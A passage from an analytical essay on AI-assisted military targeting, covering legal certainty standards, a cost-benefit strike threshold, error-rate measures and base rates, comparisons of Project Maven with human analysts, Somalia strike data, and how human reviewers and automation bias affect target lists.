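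President Biden tightened the policy again in October 2022. For strikes outside Iraq and Syria, operators needed the president's permission and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, according to Kokotakis (2023). CBS News reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits on such strikes. The evidence required for the same kind of strike has changed with each administration since 2013, even though the treaties have not changed.

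In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants. The court treated these men as civilians who lose their protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. It required thoroughly verified information about each man's identity and activities, placed a heavy burden of proof on the army, and called for careful verification in cases of doubt. The army also had to arrest a suspect instead if that was feasible, weigh the harm to bystanders, and hold an independent investigation after each attack. Unless an army checks its past strikes, it can't know how often the identifications it considered certain were right.

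The court gave no percentage, and some lawyers think it is a mistake to look for one. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) criticise the tendency to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. In 2021 the United States, which still opposed a presumption of civilian status at the time, objected that NATO's version of the presumption might demand a degree of certainty that ignores "the realities of combat".

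### The secret rules and the war in Iran

Most of the detail needed to answer these questions is secret. The copy of the standing rules released in 2023 shows the general principles of self-defence, but the text following "Aircrews may engage an airborne object" is redacted. Censors also removed most of the supplemental measures, the list of permissions and restrictions that commanders use to assemble the rules for a particular mission. They removed everything under the heading "Civilians".

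The rules for the 2026 campaign in Iran are not public either. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau, writing in a personal capacity, says that analysts verified the intelligence, legal teams reviewed it and commanders made the final decisions. It does not say what level of certainty was required, how many sources were needed or when targets had to be rechecked. Fecteau also warns that reviewers may increasingly confirm the model's reasoning instead of challenging it independently. In September 2025, Hegseth told senior officers that US forces don't fight with "stupid rules of engagement", which suggests the rules were looser but doesn't show what they were.

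The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* covered terrorist targets outside areas of active hostilities, so its near-certainty standard would not have governed a war against the Iranian state. American commanders probably declared Iran's armed forces hostile and applied a standard of reasonable certainty, as in earlier wars. Nobody outside the system can tell how they applied that standard to individual buildings on a list of thousands of targets.

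### A simple threshold

A soldier can apply "reasonable certainty" without putting a number on it, but someone has to choose a numerical cut-off for a program that scores possible targets. The simplest way is to compare the benefit of a correct strike with the harm from a wrong one.

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the benefit of a correct strike, and C the cost of a wrong one. B is what remains after subtracting the expected harm to bystanders. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of attacking is

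pB − (1 − p)C.

This is at least zero when

p ≥ C/(B + C).

If a wrong strike is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent. A commander who accepts targets at 80 per cent certainty is therefore acting as if killing the wrong people were only four times as bad as hitting the right target is good, and should be able to defend that ratio.

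The same threshold can also determine when a target's verification expires. Suppose staff are 98 per cent sure today that a warehouse is in military use, the threshold is 90 per cent, and about 5 per cent of such warehouses lose their military use each year. Without new information, certainty falls to the threshold after about 20 months. If the target is instead a vehicle at a particular spot, and half of such vehicles drive away within an hour, certainty falls to the threshold after about seven minutes. A single revalidation period for all targets would therefore be far too long for some or needlessly short for others.

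Further checks can be worthwhile even when a target is above the threshold. If an attacker is 95 per cent certain of a target and C is nine times B, attacking now has an expected value of 0.5B. A check that would reveal any mistake raises this to 0.95B, so it is worth making if the effort and delay reduce the value by less than 0.45B. That is a strong case for checking the warehouse again, but there may be no time to check a launcher that is about to fire.

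### Can the values be weighed at all?

The most obvious problem is that people disagree about the values of B and C. Destroying a launcher may save a city or make no difference to the war, and planners usually learn which only afterwards, if ever. An attacker may also give foreign civilians less weight than its own, or set C after deciding how many targets it wants. The formula can't prevent this, but anyone who sees the numbers can see what the attacker chose.

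The value of p is also uncertain. A classifier's score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent probability only if nine in ten targets with that score have turned out to be lawful in similar conditions. If the true figure is 75 per cent, a target may pass a carefully chosen threshold that it should fail.

A deeper objection is that people have a right not to be killed, which a large enough military benefit can't cancel. Suppose C is nine and an ordinary fighter is worth one, so the threshold is 90 per cent. If a senior commander is worth ten, the threshold for killing him falls to 47 per cent. An attacker could then deliberately kill a man who is more likely than not to be someone else, because killing the commander would be so valuable.

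In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017), the legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that soldiers must not deliberately kill someone unless they reasonably believe that the person is a legitimate target. Part of his case is that killing an innocent person is normally worse than failing to prevent a death. A soldier who wrongly shoots a civilian has done something worse than one who wrongly spares a fighter, even if the fighter later kills somebody. On this view, a possible target's importance can't make up for weak evidence about who he is.

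A critic can reply that "reasonable belief" still implies a numerical threshold, even if it doesn't state one. Some risk of error is unavoidable, so the standard must allow some, and choosing how much seems to involve the same weighing. Long lists make this problem worse. If each of 1,000 men is 95 per cent likely to be a fighter, a soldier might reasonably believe that each one is, even though the commander knows that about 50 are not.

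In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, on the killer's evidence, that the person was innocent. A strike made with 60 per cent confidence that the target is legitimate is then worse than one made with 95 per cent confidence, even if both kill a civilian. In *In Dubious Battle* (2018), he argues that people who believe in rights can still reason with probabilities, by giving great weight to the wrong of killing someone who is not liable to be killed. This approach avoids a sharp moral difference between 89 and 91 per cent confidence, and explains why more evidence remains valuable after an attacker has reached some minimum level of certainty.

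Haque's side can fairly reply that any finite weight can be outweighed, so if the stakes are high enough, Lazar's method may still permit an attack on somebody who is probably innocent. Lazar could accept this in extreme cases, as many people would if the alternative were losing a city. But commanders tend to overrate the importance of their targets, so a rule that relaxes when they judge a target important will do so too often.

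Targeting rules would be safer if they combined the two accounts. A fixed minimum level of certainty would apply however valuable the target was, and the formula could only raise the requirement, for example where a mistake would kill a family. Someone would still have to judge how much error is acceptable when setting the minimum, but they would do so before the operation and without a particular target in mind.

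### Average and marginal certainty

Each of these accounts applies to a single attack, but officials usually describe the accuracy of a whole list, which can differ greatly from the certainty about any one target on it. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 targets by how likely each is to be lawful, and its probabilities are accurate.

| Number of targets | Probability that each is lawful | Expected errors |
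| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 99% | 4 |
| 300 | 93% | 21 |
| 200 | 82% | 36 |
| 100 | 61% | 39 |
| **1,000** | **90% on average** | **100** |

The list of 1,000 targets is 90 per cent correct, so its nomination error share, e, is 10 per cent. Yet 300 of the targets fall below a 90 per cent certainty threshold, and they account for 75 of the 100 expected errors. If a correct strike has a benefit of B and a wrong one does harm of 9B, attacking the 700 targets that meet the threshold yields a net benefit of 450B. Attacking the other 300 produces a net loss of 450B, so attacking the whole list yields no net benefit.

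This happens because a cut-off sets the lowest certainty a force will accept, and targets well above it raise the average. A commander who wants more targets has to lower the cut-off, and each new batch is less certain than the ones before. In this example, adding the last 100 targets lowers the average only from 93 to 90 per cent, although nearly four in ten of those 100 are wrong. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Israel's use of Lavender likewise reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted.

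A random sample from the list would give the reassuring figure of 90 per cent. To find out whether the cut-off is defensible, staff would have to sample the targets just above it and check how many are lawful.

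## Comparing machine and human error rates

Defenders of machine-generated targets often argue that software makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, and critics often argue the reverse. Testing either claim requires a way to count mistakes, and the same program can score very well or very badly depending on which of several methods is used.

### Ways to count mistakes

In an invented example, a program scans records on 500,000 people, 30,000 of whom are fighters. It finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Its list therefore contains 27,000 fighters and 23,500 other people.

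| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate (fighters left off the list) | 3,000 of 30,000 | 10% |
| False alarm rate (other people put on the list) | 23,500 of 470,000 | 5% |
| Accuracy per person (people classified correctly) | 473,500 of 500,000 | 94.7% |
| Nomination error share, e (entries on the list that are wrong) | 23,500 of 50,500 | 46.5% |

The company that sells this program could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, although only 53 per cent of the people on its list are fighters. Accuracy per person is a nearly useless measure here because fighters are so rare that a program listing no one would score 94 per cent.

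The nomination error share matters most to the people on the list. It depends on the quality of the program and also on the base rate, which is the share of fighters among the people scanned. If b is the base rate, s the share of fighters the program finds and f its false alarm rate, then

e = (1 − b)f / [bs + (1 − b)f].

With s at 90 per cent and f at 5 per cent throughout, the same program gives very different lists in different places:

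| Share of fighters among those scanned | Share of the list that is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 85% |
| 6% | 47% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 60% | 4% |

An error share measured in one war therefore can't simply be applied to another, or from a front line to a city. At a base rate of 6 per cent, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent to reduce the error share to 10 per cent, the figure reported for Israel's Lavender system.

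Base rates also help explain why US planners would accept cruder recognition software at sea. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, describes their reasoning in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). If civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of ocean, almost everything left in it belongs to the enemy, so software that can detect ships but not identify them may be good enough.

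Another measure, wrong strikes per hundred, differs from e because commanders don't attack everything on a list. If they attacked only the 10,000 highest-scoring people in the example, and 1,000 of those were not fighters, there would be 10 wrong strikes per hundred, even though nearly half of the full list is wrong. The total number of wrong strikes also depends on the number of strikes. A force that halves its rate of wrong strikes but attacks four times as many targets will hit twice as many wrong ones.

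All of these measures depend on what counts as a correct answer. In October 2019, US special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near Barisha, Syria. During the raid, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the account of a passenger named Barakat, who said he was going home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and the two friends with him died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

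If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the strike was still wrong. That detection would count as a success in a test of vehicle recognition.

### Published figures for machines

The best-known comparison dates from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow (York, 2024, *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*). These figures are out of date because the software has changed a great deal since. Maven had trouble with snow because, Manson says, nobody had adapted its algorithms to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in 2022. Staff had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using images that included the column of tanks approaching Kyiv.

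The comparison was hard to interpret even when it was made, because it gives no false alarm rate for either the analysts or the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks. The analysts find 84 of them but also mistake 45 other vehicles for tanks, so 35 per cent of their list is wrong. The software finds 60 tanks and mistakes 9 other vehicles for tanks, so 13 per cent of its list is wrong. The analysts find more tanks, but a strike based on the software's list is less likely to hit the wrong vehicle. With different false alarm rates, the analysts could find more tanks and also have the more accurate list, and the published figures are compatible with either result.

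The same ambiguity may explain why accounts of Maven's earliest version disagree. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its trials in December 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Software can recognise most of the vehicles in a video and still mark even more rocks and shadows as vehicles. The 80 per cent figure also comes from the Middle East, whereas Kraus is describing Somalia. Manson's book puts accuracy on new terrain in uncertain conditions below 30 per cent, and at times below 10.

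A program that makes mistakes is less dangerous if its confidence scores show when it is likely to be wrong. In 2021 the US Air Force described an experimental target recognition program whose scores did not. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, developers had trained the program on images of a single surface-to-surface missile, taken by one sensor at a slanting angle. When they gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson said its confidence was still 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data.

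An error like this would badly mislead a commander who used the previous section's 90 per cent threshold, where a wrong strike does 9B of harm. The commander would believe that each strike had an expected value of at least zero, but if each target really has a 25 per cent chance of being lawful, the expected value is 0.25B − 0.75 × 9B, or −6.5B.

Armed forces are unusually likely to lack training images. A company developing driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians from more angles, but an air force can't easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. Some developers add artificial images, which help only to the extent that they resemble what the sensor will record in a war.

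The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer comparison of Maven with its own analysts. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no error rate. Manson reported in March 2026 that attempts to put target recognition on board drones had failed, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributed the failure partly to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of drone. Given how fast AI has improved overall, current models probably do much better on ordinary images than the ones tested in 2024. It is not publicly known how much better they do against camouflage, decoys and smoke.

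### The human record

Analysts and pilots make serious mistakes too. Much of the public evidence comes from Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation that works for the armed forces. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand incidents of civilian harm in military operations. Using a method CNA had developed to study friendly fire, its researchers reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, data recorded by combat systems and press accounts, then looked for recurring causes.

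One cause of human error was misassociation. In an incident in Iraq, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly troops. The same error can happen when a drone crew loses sight of a suspect's car and resumes following a different one. In other cases, soldiers misjudged people's behaviour. At checkpoints and around convoys in Iraq, US troops caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005, mostly by firing on people who seemed threatening.

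CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), an earlier summary of this work, sorts civilian harm into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification. The share of incidents that involved misidentification would not by itself show how often strikes hit the wrong target, because the incidents include only strikes that harmed civilians. If, for example, 4 strikes in 100 harmed civilians and half of those involved misidentification, 2 strikes in 100 hit the wrong target. The true rate would be higher if investigators had recorded some of the misidentified men as fighters, because those strikes would not be in the data.

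A total of civilian deaths is also a poor measure of how well anyone identifies targets, because misidentification is only one cause of those deaths. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists strikes where the crew failed to detect civilians nearby, where the bomb set off a second explosion, and where someone walked into the area after the weapon was released. In each case the target itself may have been lawful, and better target recognition would do little to prevent a second explosion.

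Lewis and Ilachinski prefer to track the share of strikes that harm civilians. In January 2011, CNA noticed this rate rising for several types of operation in Afghanistan and alerted the international force's headquarters. The headquarters changed its procedures, and the rate fell again. An earlier set of changes had reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year. The human error rate therefore depends on training, orders, time and equipment, so it is not a fixed benchmark for judging a machine. A force that improves these conditions may gain as much as one that buys new software.

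A rate can also mislead when conditions change. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the rate depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately puts civilians in danger, so a higher rate in one campaign doesn't prove that its crews were more careless.

New technology has disappointed on this measure before. Using military data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011, Lewis found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by conventional aircraft, Common Dreams (2013) reported. President Obama said the opposite in 2013, that conventional air power was less precise than drones and likely to cause more civilian casualties. A drone can watch a target for hours and bomb it accurately, but its crew can still misunderstand what they are watching.

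### The Kabul strike

The best-known recent example is the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. US forces misidentified the people they were attacking and killed 10 civilians, including seven children, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025) reports that the Air Force's Inspector General concluded that a lack of high-resolution video played a role.

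Maven had no part in the strike, but a member of its team later blamed Google, which had left the project after its employees protested. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Kraus, he wrote that the ten people killed would have lived if the effort to apply AI to drone video had not been delayed. Lewis and Ilachinski concluded, more cautiously, that several uses of AI might have helped to avert the strike, such as software that monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew when more people appear.

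A warning that children were nearby could plausibly have stopped the strike. But the crew's first mistake was misidentifying the target, and recognising objects doesn't establish who someone is. The case is much stronger evidence for using AI as an additional alarm than for the claim that AI would have picked the right target.

Individual cases show errors by both humans and machines, but a handful of famous disasters can't establish an error rate for either. The computer on the *Vincennes* correctly recorded a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a civilian code, but the US Navy's investigation found that the crew had misread or misreported these data. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's American operators fired, killing the jet's two crew members, as Brookings' *Understanding the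 errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts.

### Official and independent counts

Calculating an error rate for human targeting requires a reliable count of wrong strikes, and official counts are often far too low. The Pentagon's report on 2017 attributed no civilian deaths in Somalia to US operations, but Defense One noted that witnesses had described five civilian deaths in a drone strike on the village of Illimey that December. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists". A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019).

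The command also knew of allegations that it did not accept. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that US and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The United States acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for that year. The Nation reported that Amnesty International investigated five strikes and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths. Amnesty didn't choose those strikes at random, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole campaign, but they do show that the official figure of zero was wrong.

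Other campaigns show similar gaps. The monitoring group Airwars counted at least 7,200 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria from 2014, which The Cipher Brief contrasts with a far lower official total. The Pentagon has occasionally accepted large numbers. In 2026, it acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen the year before, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Zahn's *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (2026) points out that the official report that acknowledged these deaths left dozens of other victims from 2025 unaccounted for.

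Even the number of strikes is uncertain. *Back Again* (2023) counted 329 likely US air strikes in Somalia in Airwars's records, of which Africa Command had claimed only 245. Independent monitors rely heavily on local news and witnesses, who may not know which country's aircraft dropped a bomb or whether a dead man was a fighter.

These gaps bias comparisons with machines in both directions. Engineers who test software on labelled images count every mistake, but the human record in war contains only the mistakes that somebody discovered and proved, which makes people look better than they are. But that record comes from real wars against enemies who were hiding, while many software tests use cleaner data, which can make the software look better than it is.

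### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published the first prominent attempt to test whether civilian harm changed when Maven arrived. The Pentagon fielded Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, so the reporter, Namir Shabibi, compared Airwars's records from the two years before that date with those from the two years after. The counts below come from the article as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the death rates are calculated from those counts.

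| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If the earlier rate of deaths per strike had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate for the other 19.

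The change in the rate could easily be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). That is a rise of about 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. Deaths per strike are even less stable, since a single strike can kill ten people.

The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that US forces could then attack anyone they judged to belong to the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas under Obama they had mostly needed to show a threat to the United States. The near-certainty standard no longer applied, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. Even without AI,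 those changes would probably have increased the number of strikes and the share that went wrong.

The increase had begun before Maven reached Somalia, near the end of Trump's first year. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia that year, more than triple the number in the year before. The Intercept's article itself mentions the looser rules, along with greater use of private contractors.

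It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven. Kraus says the special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They later began using it with a contractor's help, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human observers had missed. Some of the 153 strikes "after Maven" therefore took place while the system was switched off. The Pentagon has not disclosed which of the others used it, and The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible".

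The counts are also uncertain. Together the two periods contain at least 104 civilian deaths, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 for all declared or likely US actions since 2007. The minimum for four years is higher than the minimum for almost nineteen, probably because the new analysis includes alleged strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement. Strikes in Somalia are hard to attribute. A UN analysis of 74 air strikes in 2016 and 2017, described by Horn Diplomat, found that only 14 were US-supported and attributed most of the civilian casualties to Kenya.

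The Intercept's conclusion that there is no evidence of Maven reducing harm is fair, as far as these data go. The data also can't show that Maven increased harm. The same table could have resulted if the software had prevented a quarter of the mistakes while the looser rules added others.

A better analysis would separate the effect of the rule change from that of the software. It could compare the nine months between March and December 2017, when the looser rules already applied, with the period after operators had begun to rely on Maven. It would also need a list of the strikes in which they used it. The Pentagon could supply that list, but the military is disclosing less. Africa Command stopped publishing its assessments of civilian casualties in 2025, and it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp,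 2026).

### The case for the machines

Advocates have plausible reasons to expect machines to make fewer mistakes than humans. A key member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he said. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

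Their strongest argument is that software can examine evidence that nobody would otherwise look at. CSIS writes that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, and that one analyst would have needed 85 years to study a single day's images from one commercial satellite company. Software that searches this material may find a family in a building that everyone believed was empty. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If the software reverses those proportions, people could check targets more carefully, provided their commanders don't use the time to attack more targets.

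Lewis and Ilachinski propose tools to catch the mistakes they found. Software could compare the picture used for a casualty estimate with a newer one and point out additional cars beside the building. It could also warn a crew that they are no longer following the vehicle they started with, or that there is a red cross on a roof. These tools add warnings but no targets, so a false alarm would waste time rather than kill a civilian. Australia's armed forces have already run field trials of software that recognises protected symbols. But Lewis and Ilachinski observe that armed forces have generally not sought equipment to protect civilians.

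The Pentagon has made one measurable claim, that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that saving time isn't the same as improving accuracy. They are right, and most of the advocates' evidence has a similar gap. CSIS says that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it infers this from people's ability to validate the software's labels, not from a count of wrong labels. One Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people always say the technology will save lives without specifying how. Lewis and Ilachinski do specify how, but there is still no measurement of whether it happens.

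### The nearest published comparison

The US Air Force has directly compared people and software, though on planning and not on identifying targets. In the DASH-3 exercise in Las Vegas in September 2025, military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain and several AI tools worked on the same problems, such as planning an air strike or protecting a drifting ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human teams' plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and the software took less than one.

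The large margin overstates the software's advantage. The best tool achieved the 97 per cent, and the Air Force compared it with typical human performance instead of the best human team. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that organisers deliberately gave the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data, while the winning company had cleaned up and reformatted the whole briefing package for its software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

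In an earlier round, DASH-2, the software was only about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. A ranking of people and machines can therefore change within weeks, so any figure needs a date and a software version.

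In both rounds the facts in the briefing were true by design, so a planner told that a building was a missile depot didn't have to check. The exercises do at least show that an air force can give people and machines the same problems and publish the scores.

### What a fair test would need

No public data support a like-for-like comparison of how often people and current AI systems identify the wrong target. The 2024 figures are old and omit false alarms, the Air Force contests tested a different skill, and casualty records mix misidentification with other causes. The war in Iran won't make the comparison possible, even if the Pentagon releases complete records. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, which leaves very few strikes made without it for comparison.

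A useful test would give machines and humans the same targets, with the same images and intercepts. It would include decoys, outdated files, bad weather, and civilian objects in the proportion that operators encounter. If half of the objects in the test are military, but only 6 per cent of those in the field are, the test will greatly understate e. Testers can correct for this if they publish the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately, because the formula above then gives the error share for any base rate.

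Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the whole system, including the model, the data, the screen, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. That suggests comparing analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software under the time limits of a real campaign. Armed forces use the third arrangement, and testers can't work out its error rate from the other two because people may overlook the software's mistakes or correct them.

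A test comparing machine and human error rates would have to be large, because serious forces presumably make few mistakes. With about 1,100 targets in each of two separate groups, it would have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 2 per cent error rate from a 4 per cent one. That is a lot of target files for a laboratory, but about one day's work in the opening phase of the Iran war. A force could collect the data by having a second team, which hadn't seen the software's output, examine a random sample of the force's target nominations.

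The hardest requirement is an answer key that comes from neither the software nor the analysts who worked with it. For vehicles and buildings, testers can put real launchers and lorries on a training range, or use old cases in which inspectors later visited the site. For people, such a key may be impossible to produce, because often no one establishes whether a dead man belonged to an armed group. If the army that killed him records him as a fighter because its software rated him as one, the software will appear to have been right.

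## What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer who checks a machine's target list can approve a wrong nomination or reject a correct one, so describing the review's accuracy takes two numbers. The catch rate, c, is the fraction of wrong nominations the reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate, r, is the fraction of correct nominations the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a program nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are not lawful, so the nomination error share, e, is 10 per cent. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50 per cent and a false rejection rate of 5 per cent stops 50 of the 100 wrong targets and 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 905 targets, of which 50 are wrong, so the wrong share of the list has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5.5. In general, the wrong share after review is

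e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)].

Other reviewers would do better or worse with the same 1,000 targets:

| Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong targets left | Lawful targets lost | Wrong share after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5% | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 50 | 360 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 95 | 45 | 10% |

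An officer could produce the last row by rejecting every twentieth target without looking at any of them. Review makes a list more accurate only if c is higher than r, so a force can't show that its review works just by reporting how many targets its reviewers rejected.

The number of lawful targets a reviewer blocks for each wrong one also depends on how many of the nominations are wrong. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the reviewer in the second row would stop 5 wrong targets and about 50 lawful ones. Staff can resubmit some lawful targets, such as a warehouse, with better evidence, but a launcher may be gone by then.

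### What lowers the catch rate

If a reviewer sees only the machine's label and score, c and r will be equal among targets with the same label and score, unless the reviewer knows something else, such as that the unit using a warehouse left last month.

Seeing the evidence helps reviewers catch some kinds of mistake more than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came close to measuring c and r directly, though in office work. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, and each participant could see the original table. Participants caught 82 per cent of garbled numbers and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Only 21 per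 cent accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction. Reviewers of targets may similarly be good at noticing a wrong grid reference but poor at noticing that a building's legal status has changed.

A reviewer who relies on the same evidence as the machine tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 wrong targets come from an outdated database that the reviewer also consults, and 40 come from misread images. If the reviewer catches 5 per cent of the database errors and 80 per cent of the image errors, the overall catch rate is 35 per cent. Even if the reviewer caught every image error, the rate would rise only to 43 per cent.

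The software may also have removed evidence that would have raised doubts. War on the Rocks (2026) calls one version of this the "triage trap". The system filters out competing hypotheses and presents a single best target, so the commander never compares the alternatives.

The evidence on whether more time improves review is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), wrong advice made them abandon a judgement that had been on the right side of a clinical threshold. This happened about as often with time pressure as without it, although the resulting errors were larger under pressure. But in both experiments people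 had time to look at the material. A reviewer who doesn't have time to open the target file can do no better than judge by the label and score alone.

Reviewers also reject less often when rejecting takes more work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. That group caught fewer errors and rejected fewer correct figures. An interface that lets reviewers approve a target with one click but requires a written justification to reject it would probably have the same effect.

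A more accurate machine can make its reviewers worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Suppose engineers cut a program's error share from 10 to 5 per cent, and the reviewers relax so much that c, the share of wrong targets they catch, drops from 50 to 20 per cent. If r, the share of correct targets they reject, stays at 5 per cent, the wrong share after review falls only from 5.5 to 4.2 per cent.

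### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the system. A person may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject machine output that deserved trust. Each tendency has contributed to a well-known military disaster.

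Besides the British Tornado, American Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot died. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute both accidents partly to failures in the missile system's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Human error also contributed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. The excessive trust in automation was therefore partly a matter of policy, and training operators to be more sceptical would not have been enough to correct it.

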